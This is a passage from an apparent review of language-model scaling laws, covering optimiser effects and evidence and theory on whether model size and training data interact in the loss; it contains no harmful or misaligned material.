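Under this law, the optimiser changes the coefficient of the data term but not the exponents, so the best tokens-per-parameter ratio changes by the same factor at every compute budget. With the AdamW constants above, switching to Muon on the OLMo models roughly halves this ratio, because Muon reaches a lower loss on the same text and more of the compute can go into parameters. The factor doesn't transfer well, since it is 2.08 on one combination of models and text and 1.41 on the other.

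When Volkova and colleagues fitted only models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the losses at 1.5 billion, the shared law had less than half the error of the separate fits for every optimiser, though 1.5 billion is only about twice the largest size in the fit. The shared law is much worse at describing the runs used to fit it. On the OLMo models, its reported fitting error is 22 to 27 times that of the separate fits. If these are mean squared errors in the logarithm of the loss, which the team fitted, the typical error rises from about 0.35% to 1.7%, or 0.04 nats on a loss of 2.4. Sharing exponents may therefore stabilise forecasts even if the true exponents differ somewhat, because fitting two constants instead of five reduces the error from overfitting.

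Some of these optimisers also need more computation per step, so better data efficiency doesn't necessarily mean faster training. When the team replaced D with training time on their hardware, Muon's advantage almost vanished (1.01), while SOAP kept a factor of 1.44. These figures depend heavily on the implementation.

### Whether the optimiser changes the exponent

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that the optimiser can change α, the size exponent. They used random-feature regression, a simplified network in which the hidden layer keeps its random initial values and only the output layer is trained, so they could imitate each optimiser with a simple mathematical rule. On data with a spread of variation similar to that of natural language, α was 0.12 for plain gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for a stand-in for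 Muon. The gap was small on data that varied about equally in all directions, and it mostly grew as the data became more uneven.

If this held for language models, a shared α would be wrong, and Muon's advantage would grow with every doubling of model size. But the evidence is fairly weak. The model tested has no feature learning, and the error bars on the first two exponents are about ±0.07. Gradient descent also ran for 2,000 steps at every size, so larger models may have been further from convergence, which would flatten their curve and lower the exponent.

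Results from real language models point the other way. Ramani and Jain cite Wen and colleagues, who found that the speed-up from Muon and SOAP over AdamW shrank from about 1.4 times at small scale to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. They also cite Chen and colleagues, who kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters by scaling the settings carefully. Volkova and colleagues cite evidence that incorrect scaling of the settings can eliminate the gains. If the shrinkage is real, ρ_D depends on model size, and the loss under Muon is not additive even if the loss under AdamW is. If the shrinkage comes from poor tuning, it is another recipe error that looks like an interaction.

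## Tests of whether model size and data interact

Most of the studies described so far assumed that the size and data terms add, and estimated only the constants. Since mid-2025, several teams have tested that assumption. Each found signs that model size and data interact, although the strength of the interaction varies a lot between sets of runs, and some of it may come from the training recipe.

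### The prediction

The four-run test can be written as an equation. For a small model with N₁ parameters, a large one with N₂, and a small and a large amount of text, D₁ and D₂, the additive form requires that

L(N₁,D₁) − L(N₂,D₁) − L(N₁,D₂) + L(N₂,D₂) = 0.

The left side is the large model's advantage with little text minus its advantage with a lot of text. If this difference is negative, extra parameters help more when there is more training text.

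Under the coupled law, L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k, the combination is negative when k is below 1. Take k = 0.4 and a size term of 1, and let the larger model halve the size term. If the data term is also 1, the bracket falls from 2 to 1.5 and the loss above E falls from 1.32 to 1.18, a gain of 0.14. With enough text to lower the data term to 0.25, the bracket falls from 1.25 to 0.75 and the loss above E from 1.09 to 0.89, a gain of 0.20. The combination is therefore 0.14 − 0.20 = −0.06. With k = 1, both gains would be 0.5 and the combination would be zero.

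How parameters are counted doesn't affect this test. Leaving out the embedding table, for example, changes the values of N₁ and N₂ but not the four losses, so a law that is additive under one count is additive under any other.

### Farseer

In June 2025 Li and colleagues, the team behind Step Law, published a scaling law called Farseer. They trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million Nvidia H100 GPU hours. The main grid has 21 model sizes, from 201 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained each size on 11 to 18 amounts of text between 1 billion and 512 billion tokens, with each amount √2 times the last.

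They compared each run with the next one up in data:

Δ = L(N,D) − L(N,√2·D).

The subtraction removes everything that depends on N alone. Under the additive form, what remains is a constant times 1/D^β, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes and the same line for every model size. The lines were indeed straight, with an average R² of 0.98, but their slope and height changed steadily with N. Li and colleagues therefore let the data term's coefficient and exponent depend on model size:

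L(N,D) = U(N) + V(N)/D^(w(N)).

Each of the functions U, V and w has the form exp(a·N^c + b), which makes nine constants in total. With the fitted values, the data exponent w falls from about 0.42 for the smallest model to 0.21 for the largest. The large model's data term shrinks more slowly in percentage terms, but it is also bigger, so extra text removes more of the loss. Going from 10 billion to 80 billion tokens lowers the loss by roughly 0.03 bits per character for the smallest model and 0.05 for the largest. (Bits per character are the loss per token multiplied by a constant, which leaves percentage errors unchanged.)

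The additive form, fitted to the same runs, underestimated the loss for small amounts of text and overestimated it for large amounts. On runs outside the grid, including one with 25.1 billion parameters, its average error was 2.68%, compared with 0.50% for Farseer. Li and colleagues call this a 433% reduction in error, but error cannot fall by more than 100%, and the correct figure is 81%.

The forecasts improved as the fit included larger models. When Li and colleagues fitted only models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, the error on held-out models of 6.4 billion was 0.60%. Including models of up to 5.4 billion reduced it to 0.06%. They also refitted the law to models trained on a mixture of English and Chinese, and the error on held-out models of 3.2 billion parameters was 0.08%.

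### Looser fits to the Chinchilla runs

In January 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues used the 240 recovered Chinchilla runs to compare the additive formula with methods that assume much less about how loss depends on model size and data. They fitted each method to a random 80% of the runs, measured its error on the other 20%, and repeated this 20 times. A small neural network and a kernel regression, which predicts each loss mainly from nearby runs, both had roughly half the formula's mean squared error on the held-out runs. On one of the team's own grids of small transformers, the formula's error was 30 to 40 times that of the other two methods.

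Fitting a separate curve in D for each model size gave a mean squared error of 0.000078, compared with 0.000477 for the two-variable formula. This reduced the typical error from about 0.022 nats to 0.009. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the improvement is unsurprising because the separate curves have many more constants.

Neither comparison isolates an interaction. The neural network could do better only because the true curves in N and D are not exact power laws, in which case an additive law with differently shaped curves might do just as well. The kernel regression comes closer to a proper test because its prediction is a sum of parts that depend on N, on D and on both. Comparing it with a fit that omits the joint part would test additivity without assuming power laws.

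The compute-optimal results barely changed. The neural network's loss surface gave allocation exponents of a = 0.482 and b = 0.504, and the additive formula gave a = 0.513 and b = 0.487. A developer who wants only the best split therefore loses little by using the additive formula on these runs. The agreement is not evidence for additivity, though, because a coupled law has the same rule for the best split.

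### Repeated text

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, came close to running the four-run test, but their models saw the same text many times. They trained five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, and tuned the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight decay. For each size, they measured how much the loss rose when the model had fewer than 400 million unique tokens. The additive form predicts the same increase at every model size, but the increase was greater for larger models.

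They then proposed a law, SoftQ, that couples model size and unique data. It fitted and predicted the losses better than the additive form, and it also did better on an independent set of runs by Kim and colleagues. Both forms have five constants, so extra constants can't explain SoftQ's advantage.

However, this is weak evidence about ordinary training, where each token appears once, because the overfitting penalty that Lovelace and colleagues measured produces an interaction of the same sign on repeated text alone.

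### Measuring the mixed derivative

In August 2026, Videau and colleagues reported the most detailed test on fresh text, using a coupled law they call Skaling. They used 404 of the Farseer runs and 134 of their own. Their runs, called SK-Grid, cover models with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, trained on 316 million to 316 billion tokens.

Their first test assumed no formula for the loss. For each run, they fitted a smooth surface to the nearest runs, weighting closer runs more heavily, and used it to estimate the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D. This derivative is the limiting form of the four-run combination as the runs get closer together. The estimates were mostly negative on the Farseer runs.

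Videau and colleagues' estimates have a consistent sign. This is better evidence of an interaction than the point they stress, that the estimates are non-zero across the whole grid, because noise alone would produce non-zero estimates. The paper also reports that the mixed derivative shrinks as a power law in N and D, with exponents of about −1.1. Converting from logarithmic to ordinary units divides the result by N and by D, which accounts for −1 of each exponent. The remaining −0.1 means that the interaction, measured per doubling of model size and data, fades by only about 7% each time either one doubles.

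The ordinary derivatives show the same pattern, but the effect is smaller. With ten times as much text, an extra parameter reduced loss by about 35% more, and with ten times as many parameters, an extra token reduced it by about 17% more. In the additive form, both figures would be zero.

Under the coupled law, the exponents behind these two effects, 0.13 and 0.07, should equal (1−k)·β times the data term's share of the bracket and (1−k)·α times the size term's share, respectively. With the fitted k = 0.41, α = 0.32 and β = 0.39, the shares are 57% and 37%. They add up to 94% instead of the expected 100%, which is good agreement for a law with only one more constant than Chinchilla's.

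Videau and colleagues acknowledge that Busbridge and colleagues had already used this law in a 2025 study of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Busbridge and colleagues noted in a footnote that leaving the exponents free improved the fit, but they didn't examine the interaction itself.

### Forecasting held-out runs

To test the laws' forecasts, Videau and colleagues held out random runs inside the grid, the largest models, the runs with the most text, and a few runs beyond the grid in both directions. They fitted each law twice, once to the full grid and once to an L-shaped set of runs that take less compute because either the model is small or there is little text. The table gives the average percentage error in the predicted loss.

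| Runs used for the fit | Law | Inside the grid | Larger models | More text | Far beyond both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, full grid | Additive | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| | Coupled | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 |
| SK-Grid, full grid | Additive | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| | Coupled | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Farseer, edges only | Additive | 2.51 | 4.32 | 3.29 | 9.82 |
| | Coupled | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
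| SK-Grid, edges only | Additive | 2.19 | 6.09 | 3.63 | 14.63 |
| | Coupled | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.15 |

The coupled law has the lower error in every column. The additive law's errors were also systematic, with opposite signs in neighbouring corners of the grid, and reached several percent where N and D were most unequal. The coupled law was more accurate for 76% of the individual runs, by a median factor of 2.2.

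Fitting only the edges is another form of the four-run test. The edges include the small model trained on little text, the small model trained on a lot of text and the large model trained on little text. If the terms add, these three losses determine the loss of the large model trained on a lot of text. The additive law's prediction for that corner was off by 10 to 15%, and the coupled law's by 1 to 2%. The comparison on SK-Grid is imperfect, though, because neither fit was free to find its best constants. Both reached the search's upper limit for A, which was 10,000 for the additive law and 10 million for the coupled one.

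The additive form fitted the full grids with an R² of 0.995 on Farseer and 0.992 on SK-Grid. Several studies in earlier sections cited similar values as support for the formula. This evidence suggests that R² can be this high even when the interaction is large enough to make forecasts inaccurate.

The coupled law barely helped in only one result in the table, the far runs in the Farseer collection, and much of the additive law's error there seems to come from the floor, E. Videau and colleagues refitted both laws to the differences in loss between pairs of runs, which removes E from the fit, and calculated E afterwards. This cut the additive law's far error from 2.46% to 0.79%, below the coupled law's 1.55% under the same method. But it raised the additive law's error on runs with more text to 2.61%, and on SK-Grid its far error was still 3.67%, against 0.41% for the coupled law. A badly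 determined floor therefore explains only part of the additive law's error.

Developers often scale up at a fixed tokens-per-parameter ratio, so Videau and colleagues also tested forecasts at 14 such ratios. They held out the eight runs with the most compute at each ratio and fitted each law to all the remaining runs together. The average error was 2.34% for the additive law and 0.60% for the coupled one. Between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, the range most developers would choose, the additive law did worst, with an error of 3.47%. The coupled law's error was 0.88%, and a simple power law in compute, fitted separately at each ratio, did slightly better at 0.77%. A developer who has settled on a ratio near the optimum may not need a formula in N and D.

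### Where the interaction is weak

On the Farseer and SK-Grid runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. Videau and colleagues also fitted two other sets of runs, where k was much closer to 1.

The first was a set of 117 Farseer runs on computer code, with models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. On the full grid, k was 0.77, compared with 0.90 on the edges alone. The coupled law still forecast better than the additive law, but by a few tenths of a percentage point. On the full grid, the coupled law's error was 0.67% for larger models, compared with 0.93% for the additive law, and 0.26% for more text, compared with 0.60%.

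On the recovered Chinchilla runs, k was again 0.77, but the coupled law's advantage over the additive law disappeared. Inside the range of the fit, the error was 0.61% for the coupled law and 0.63% for the additive law. The coupled law did slightly better on runs with more text (0.51% against 0.63%) and slightly worse on the largest models (1.28% against 1.16%). These differences are within the scatter between refits or close to it. Although these runs made the additive formula famous, they are among the least useful for detecting whether it is wrong, partly because they don't form a regular grid.

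The coupled law can fit both kinds of result, but only because k is another constant that doesn't carry over between datasets. A fit can also lower k and raise the floor, or the reverse, without changing the predicted losses much.

### Why not add a product term?

There is a more obvious way to allow for an interaction, which is to keep Chinchilla's sum and add a term that contains both variables:

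L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/(N^μ·D^ν).

The mixed derivative of this law is μνG/(N^(μ+1)·D^(ν+1)). To match the negative values that Videau and colleagues measured, G must be negative. The product term then lowers the loss, but it shrinks towards zero as the model grows, so growing the model takes away some of the benefit. With G negative, the total loss rises with model size once

N^(α−μ) > αA·D^ν/(μ·|G|).

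The measured mixed derivative implies that μ is about 0.1, smaller than α, so the left side grows with N and eventually exceeds the right side. This happens at a smaller N when there is less text. Beyond that point, the formula predicts that a larger model has a higher loss, even with the best training settings. A positive G avoids this but gives the interaction the wrong sign.

In the coupled law, the derivative with respect to N is

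−kαA/N^(α+1) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^(k−1).

This is negative for any positive k, so a larger model always lowers the loss. When k is below 1, more text makes the bracket smaller and the last factor larger, so a larger model lowers the loss by more. The law therefore gives the correct sign for the interaction.

This is a good argument against using the product term to extrapolate to very large models or very little text, but a weaker one against using it within the range of a grid, where the loss may always fall as N increases.

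### Refitting Farseer

Videau and colleagues also fitted Farseer's nine-constant law, and it did much worse than Li and colleagues had reported. On the full Farseer grid, its error was 1.73% inside the grid, 4.13% on runs with more text and 2.43% on the far runs. The additive law had lower errors on the first two and almost the same error on the third. The pattern was similar on SK-Grid.

These numbers probably reflect the fitting procedure more than the formula. Farseer's law is flexible enough to come close to the additive one, so an error more than twice as large inside the grid suggests that the search settled on poor constants. Li and colleagues had warned about this problem. When they fitted all nine constants at once by ordinary regression, the errors were about ten times those of their own method, even after more than 30,000 attempts from different starting points. Their method first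 estimates the data exponent and coefficient for each model size from the differences between neighbouring runs, then fits smooth functions of N to those estimates, and finally fits the remaining loss.

Videau and colleagues replied that this method needs several evenly spaced amounts of text for each model size. Sparse grids don't meet this requirement, and neither do grids with runs held out. They tried the method anyway under their own protocol, and it was not significantly better, except on runs with more text, where it matched the coupled law. The two teams found similar errors for the additive law outside the grid, 2.68% in one study and 2.46% in the other, but they disagree on how well Farseer's law can do. If Farseer's law forecasts well only when fitted by one procedure on one kind of grid, it is of limited use to other teams, even if it describes the loss surface better.

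Li and colleagues and Videau and colleagues also drew opposite conclusions, from largely the same runs, about how the best tokens-per-parameter ratio changes with compute. Li and colleagues concluded that it rises steadily, which they say matches the way developers trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Developers' training choices are poor evidence for the optimum, because they often train small models past it on purpose. Videau and colleagues estimated the best ratio from the smoothed loss surface in two ways, without fitting a formula, and found that it falls as compute to the power −0.14 or −0.15. The coupled law gave an exponent of −0.11 and the additive law gave +0.03.

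At 2 × 10^25 operations, the best ratio would be about 380 tokens per parameter under the additive law and between 20 and 40 under the coupled law, but this budget is almost 5,000 times that of the largest run in the grid. On SK-Grid, the fitted coupled law has α greater than β, so the best ratio rises with compute. Evidence of an interaction therefore isn't enough to tell whether the best ratio rises or falls.

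### A test with tuned settings

Within weeks, a separate team tested the coupled law in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026). The team, a European consortium that develops open language models, trained models of six sizes, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 300 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each combination of N and D, it tried at least 15 pairs of learning rate and batch size and kept the lowest loss, so its results are closer than those of the other grids to the lowest loss over all recipes.

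The additive law again fitted well in the middle of the grid and badly at the extremes. As the amount of text grew, its errors moved in opposite directions for small and large models. Ajroldi and colleagues considered adding a product term, but found that G would have to be negative and dropped the term without reporting its error. They then fitted the coupled law without the 1.7-billion-parameter model and compared its predictions with that model's losses.

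| | Additive | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| α | 0.281 | 0.491 |
| β | 0.253 | 0.350 |
| k | 1 | 0.41 |
| Fitting error (Huber penalty) | 0.000176 | 0.0000366 |
| Typical error on the 1.7-billion model, in nats | 0.0174 | 0.0056 |

The coupled law cut the held-out error by two thirds, to about twice the variation between repeated runs. Across five training runs of the smallest model with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0027 nats.

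At this noise level, such a grid could easily detect an interaction of the size the published constants imply. The four-run combination adds up four independent errors, so its standard deviation is twice that of one run, or about 0.005 nats. With the published constants, going from 6 billion to 200 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.20 nats for the 48-million-parameter model and 0.34 for the 983-million one. These figures are approximate because the constants are averages over refits. The combination is therefore almost −0.15 nats, more than 25 times the noise.

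The value of k agrees closely with the 0.41 that Videau and colleagues found on the Farseer runs, although the text, model design and tuning all differed. The agreement may be partly luck, given the standard error of 0.03 and the other values of k. The test also extrapolates only modestly, because the held-out model is less than twice the size of the largest model in the fit. Ajroldi and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the law holds at much larger scales.

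### How much comes from the recipe

Videau and colleagues acknowledge that the training recipe can change the interaction they measure. They suggest that differences in learning-rate and batch-size policy partly explain why the Chinchilla runs look nearly additive and SK-Grid doesn't. Poor settings could hide a real interaction in the Chinchilla runs or create a false one elsewhere, as using a single learning rate for all runs would.

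SK-Grid's batch-size rule could exaggerate the interaction. Videau and colleagues based SK-Grid's settings on Step Law but refitted the coefficients, and their published batch-size rule depends on the model's compute per token, not on the amount of text. The batch therefore grows with the model, roughly as N^0.23. By contrast, Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best batch size grows mainly with the amount of text, as D^0.46, and only weakly with model size, as N^0.15.

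Under Schaipp's three-term law, increasing the batch size with model size creates a false interaction between model size and data. In SK-Grid, the batch grows by a factor of 2.3 from the smallest model to the largest. With Schaipp's exponent of 0.18 for the number of steps, extra text would appear to help the largest model roughly 16% more than the smallest, even if the true law were additive. This may help explain why k is lowest on SK-Grid, at 0.31. The false interaction is too small to explain the whole effect, since extra text helped the largest models about 1.6 times as much as the smallest in the Farseer fit and 1.7 times as much in the OpenEuroLLM fit.

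The OpenEuroLLM runs address this worry best. Neighbouring learning rates in that grid differ by a factor of two, so if the optimum lies inside the grid, the nearest setting is within a factor of √2 of it. If a twofold error raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, the rough figure used earlier, the remaining error is at most about 0.0025 nats, far below an interaction of 0.15. Weight decay could still matter, because the team didn't vary it along with the learning rate and batch size, and its best value may depend on the ratio of tokens to parameters.

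The learning-rate schedule could also matter. Ajroldi and colleagues compared losses before and after the final decay of the learning rate. The decay lowered the loss more for larger models and tended to help more later in training. It also raised the best learning rate by up to a factor of four. A team that skips the decay to save compute is therefore measuring a different loss surface, and a value of k from that surface may not apply to the finished models.

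## What theory says about adding the two terms

Videau and colleagues got their coupled law by generalising older formulas and checking the fit, not by deriving it from a model of training. The sum has more theory behind it, beginning with an argument in the Chinchilla paper's appendix, but most of that theory is too loose to distinguish the two laws.

### The Chinchilla paper's argument

Hoffmann and colleagues compare three predictors. The ideal predictor f\* knows the true probability of every next token. The second, f_N, is the best transformer with N parameters. The third, f_N,D, is the transformer that a single pass over D tokens actually produces. Its loss is

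L(f_N,D) = L(f\*) + [L(f_N) − L(f\*)] + [L(f_N,D) − L(f_N)].

The terms on the right cancel in pairs, so this identity holds for any text, architecture or training recipe. L(f\*) is the lowest possible loss. The first bracket is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which can't depend on D. The second bracket is the extra loss from imperfect training, which can depend on both N and D.

The additive form follows only if the second bracket depends on D alone, which Hoffmann and colleagues assume. They reason that the convergence rate of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters after each small batch, should depend on how smooth the loss is and not on the number of parameters. Such rates are standard for convex problems, where every local minimum is global, but training a transformer is not convex. Even for convex problems, the usual bounds include the distance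 from the starting parameters to the best ones, which can change with N. Hoffmann and colleagues' reasoning also suggested an exponent of about one half for each term, but the fit gave 0.34 and 0.28.

The assumption also can't hold for very short training. An untrained model of any size spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so small and large models start with about the same loss. With unlimited text, the large model reaches a lower loss, so it gains more from the text. This is an interaction between model size and the amount of text, with the same sign that Videau and colleagues measured. It is an open question whether the interaction has become negligible by the scales at which people fit the formula.

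### A proof for linear regression

In *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the sum for a much simpler model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs vary along infinitely many independent directions, with variance i^−s along the i-th, where s is above 1. The model receives only N random mixtures of these directions and learns one weight for each, using a single pass of SGD over D examples.

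Statisticians usually split the reducible error of such a model into three parts. The approximation error comes from having only N mixtures, the bias from training too briefly to reach the best weights, and the variance from fitting noise in the examples. Variance normally grows with N, so a large enough model should get worse, which the Chinchilla formula rules out. Lin and colleagues show why this doesn't happen here. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the reducible error is

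1/N^(s−1) + 1/D^((s−1)/s),

and the variance is min(N, D^(1/s))/D. With s = 2, the sum is 1/N + 1/√D. If N is below √D, the variance is N/D, which is less than 1/N. If N is above √D, the variance stops growing at 1/√D, the size of the data term. It therefore never outgrows the sum. Lin and colleagues call the variance strictly smaller than the other errors, but by their own formula it is smaller than the data term only by a constant factor when the model is large.

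The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, a power law in their variances, target weights that are equally strong on average in every direction, and small learning rates that decay during training. It also relies on a single pass over the data, which leaves too little time to fit the noise. Lin and colleagues suggest that variance returns when a model repeats its data, which would explain why Muennighoff and colleagues needed a more complicated formula. The overfitting penalty that Lovelace and colleagues later fitted supports this idea, since its simplest version grows with parameters per unique token, as a small model's variance does in the theory.

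The theorem also extends to targets that are easier to learn because they depend more on the strongest directions. For these targets, variance can become visible unless the learning rate is tuned, and the best learning rate falls as the amount of data grows. This is another reason to fit the formula only to well-tuned runs.

In simulations with s = 1.5, Lin and colleagues fitted the additive form and got exponents of 0.54 for size and 0.34 for data, close to the predicted 0.50 and 0.33. They did not fit a coupled form. In the theory, the data exponent is smaller than the size exponent whenever s is above 1. But the two are about equal in the converged Chinchilla refits, and the data exponent is well above the size exponent in Lovelace and colleagues' FineWeb fit.

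### Sum, maximum or something between

"Up to constant factors" means that the true error lies between fixed multiples of the formula. Such a bound is enough to establish the exponents, but not to show that the two terms add. The larger of two positive numbers x and y is always at least half of x + y, so any error that matches x + y up to constant factors also matches max(x, y).

The coupled law lies between the two. Let x be the loss above the floor with unlimited data, and y the loss above the floor with unlimited parameters. The coupled law then becomes

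L = E + (x^(1/k) + y^(1/k))^k.

At k = 1 the bracket is the sum of x and y, and as k approaches zero it approaches the larger of the two. When x and y are equal, it is 2^k times either one, or 1.33 times for k = 0.41. Lin and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with every value of k that Videau and colleagues found.

One recent theory implies that the loss depends on the larger of the two terms, not their sum. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) treat a learning task as a list of patterns whose frequencies follow a power law, with the most common learned first. The number of parameters and the amount of text each limit how far down the list a model can get, since a model can't learn a pattern it hasn't seen. Learning stops at the tighter limit, and the loss comes from the patterns beyond it. Training time sets a third limit. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*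 describes an earlier version of the idea, the quantisation model of Michaud and colleagues, in which a model's capacity determines how many of the most common skills it learns.

Under Zou and colleagues' maximum, extra parameters don't reduce the loss while data is the tighter limit, and the interaction is as strong as it can be. The exponents still match Lin and colleagues' if the number of patterns a model can hold is proportional to N. Two theories can therefore agree on both exponents but disagree on whether the terms add. The maximum is only an approximation, since a real model partly learns many patterns near the cutoff.

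### An exact loss with an interaction

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) uses a simpler model that includes the half-learned part. Each parameter has its own direction, and the directions are ordered from the fastest to learn to the slowest. Directions beyond the N-th stay untrained and contribute their full error, while the error in each trained direction shrinks at every step. Another term accounts for the noise from small batches.

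Without that noise, adding one parameter moves one direction from the untrained group to the trained group, so the loss falls by whatever error training has removed from that direction. That reduction is zero before the first step and grows with every step. A larger model therefore always gains more from longer training, and the loss is never exactly the sum of a term for model size and a term for training length.

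For one convenient choice of exponents, where the error in direction n is P/n² and its learning speed is proportional to 1/n, the loss is approximately

L = E + P/N + (P/T)·e^(−T/N).

T is proportional to the number of training steps, and so to D if the batch size is fixed. The additive approximation drops the exponential factor. The table compares the formulas for the loss above the floor at P/N = 1.

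| Size term | Data term | Sum | Exact loss | Maximum | Coupled law, k = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.12 | 4 | 4.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.37 | 1 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.02 |

The exact loss is much closer to the maximum than to the sum, and the coupled law follows it to within 2%. It is partly a coincidence that 0.45 is close to some of the values fitted to language models. With a data exponent of one third, which is more typical of language models, the exact loss in the middle row would be about 1.15, corresponding to k of roughly 0.2. The sign of the interaction doesn't depend on these choices, as long as batch noise is small.

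Li and Maddison's full model, which includes batch noise, predicted the losses of held-out language models better than the Chinchilla form did, at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used in the fit. It also has more constants and takes batch size as an input, so the improvement can't be attributed to the interaction alone.

### When the cross term takes over

An interaction can also have the opposite sign. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, study nearly the same learner as Lin and colleagues, with a constant learning rate and no noise in the targets. Up to constants, they find four terms:

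1/N^(τ₁) + 1/D^(σ₁) + 1/(N^(τ₂)·D^(σ₂)) + 1/D^(σ₃).

The first two are the familiar size and data terms. The third, the cross term, arises because the random mixing scatters a little of each strong direction across many weak ones, where training recovers it slowly. Larger models have less of this scattered error. The last term comes from SGD noise.

Which terms matter depends on how fast the input variances fall and how strongly the target depends on the leading directions. Paquette and colleagues divide the cases into four phases, some with subphases, and the plain sum gives their compute-optimal results in only one subphase. That subphase covers the same range of targets as the extended theorem of Lin and colleagues. For easier targets, Lin and colleagues' upper and lower bounds no longer match, and Paquette and colleagues' cross term becomes important.

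Their Phase II is the clearest example. Take input variances that fall as i^−2 and a target whose dependence on direction i falls as i^−0.75. Ignoring constants, the loss is

1/D^1.25 + 1/N² + 1/(N·D^0.5).

Balancing the first two terms and ignoring the cross term gives D = N^1.6. For 1,000 parameters, that means about 63,000 examples. Each of the two terms is then one millionth, but the cross term is four millionths, twice their sum. The cross term became the largest at D = N^1.33, or about 10,000 examples, and the loss has fallen slowly since then. It is better to stop training at D = N^1.33 and spend the remaining compute on a larger model. The best N then grows as compute to the power 0.43, rather than the 0.38 that the sum alone would give.

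In this stretch, more data shrinks the advantage of a larger model, because both reduce the same error. Videau and colleagues mostly found that more data increases that advantage, and both they and Ajroldi and colleagues found that a product term would need a negative coefficient to fit language models. Either language models are rarely in such a stretch, or another effect outweighs the shrinking advantage.

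Paquette and colleagues also found that the best N grows as the square root of compute over a large range of inputs and targets, which matches the Chinchilla recommendation. Some of that range lies in Phase III, where the cross term is as important as the data term, so the match isn't evidence for the plain sum over one with a cross term.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

Lin, Paquette, Zou and their colleagues all assume a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether that assumption is necessary. They built random graphs by linking each pair of nodes with the same probability, generated sequences from random walks along the links, and trained small transformers to predict the next node. Neither the links nor the walks contain a power law, yet the loss followed one in N and D.

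They then used sequences of increasing complexity. The simplest language-like data came from a bigram model, which reproduces only how often one token follows another in web text. They next used text generated by transformers with one or two layers, and finally web text itself. The table gives the average exponents for two-layer transformers.

| Training sequences | Size exponent | Data exponent |
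|---|---|---|
| Random walks, about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random walks, about 8,000 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random walks, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Language bigrams | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

On the four kinds of language-like data, the data exponent stays near 0.5 while the size exponent halves, with most of that drop occurring between bigrams and the simplest generated text. But on the random graphs, the data exponent ranges from 0.68 to 1.36. The training recipe also matters. All these models used μP, a method of scaling learning rates with width. With the standard method, the size exponent on web text was 0.35 and the data exponent was 0.51.

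Counting gives a baseline for the random walks. A learner could simply record how often each node follows each other node and use the frequencies as its predictions. For a node with d links that the data contains m times, the expected excess loss is about (d − 1)/(2m). Averaged over all nodes, this gives

L = E + B/D,

where B is the number of links minus half the number of nodes. For the graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links, B is about 49,000, so 10 million tokens would bring the loss within 0.005 nats of the floor. The transformers' data exponent of 0.75 on this graph is lower than the counting method's 1, so their loss falls more slowly with data. The counting method has no limit on model size, so it explains a data term but not how one should combine it with a size term.

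*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent with no free parameters, from how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The predictions match small language models on two text collections, but they too apply only where data is the limiting factor.

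Lin and colleagues derive the additive formula up to constants, so Barkeshli and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that it lacks theoretical support. However, no derivation covers the setting in which developers use the formula.

### Fixed exponents and small corrections

Liu and Gore defend adding the two terms without assuming power laws in the data. They attribute the data term to softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, because its corrections fade as the predictions become sharper. This gives an exponent of one third. They attribute the size term to two errors. One falls as one over the network's width, because the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions and the concepts interfere with one another. The other falls as one over its depth, because the layers average out one another's errors. At the best ratio of width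 to depth, the two errors combine into a term with an exponent of one third.

The three errors have separate origins, so Liu and Gore add them and treat any interaction as a smaller correction that fades in large, well-trained models. As evidence, they subtracted each public Pythia model's estimated final loss from its loss curve. The remaining curves coincided across sizes, as they should if the data term doesn't depend on N.

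Two results count against this account. First, Barkeshli and colleagues used the same networks on bigrams and on web text, and the size exponent halved, although Liu and Gore expect the data to change mainly the coefficients. These networks were small and shallow, so they may be too far from the large-scale limit to be a fair test. Second, if the interaction were a minor correction, it should fade much faster than the main effect. On Videau and colleagues' estimates, doubling both model size and data shrinks the benefit of a further doubling of the model by about 11% and the interaction by about 13%.

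### How far the models resemble language models

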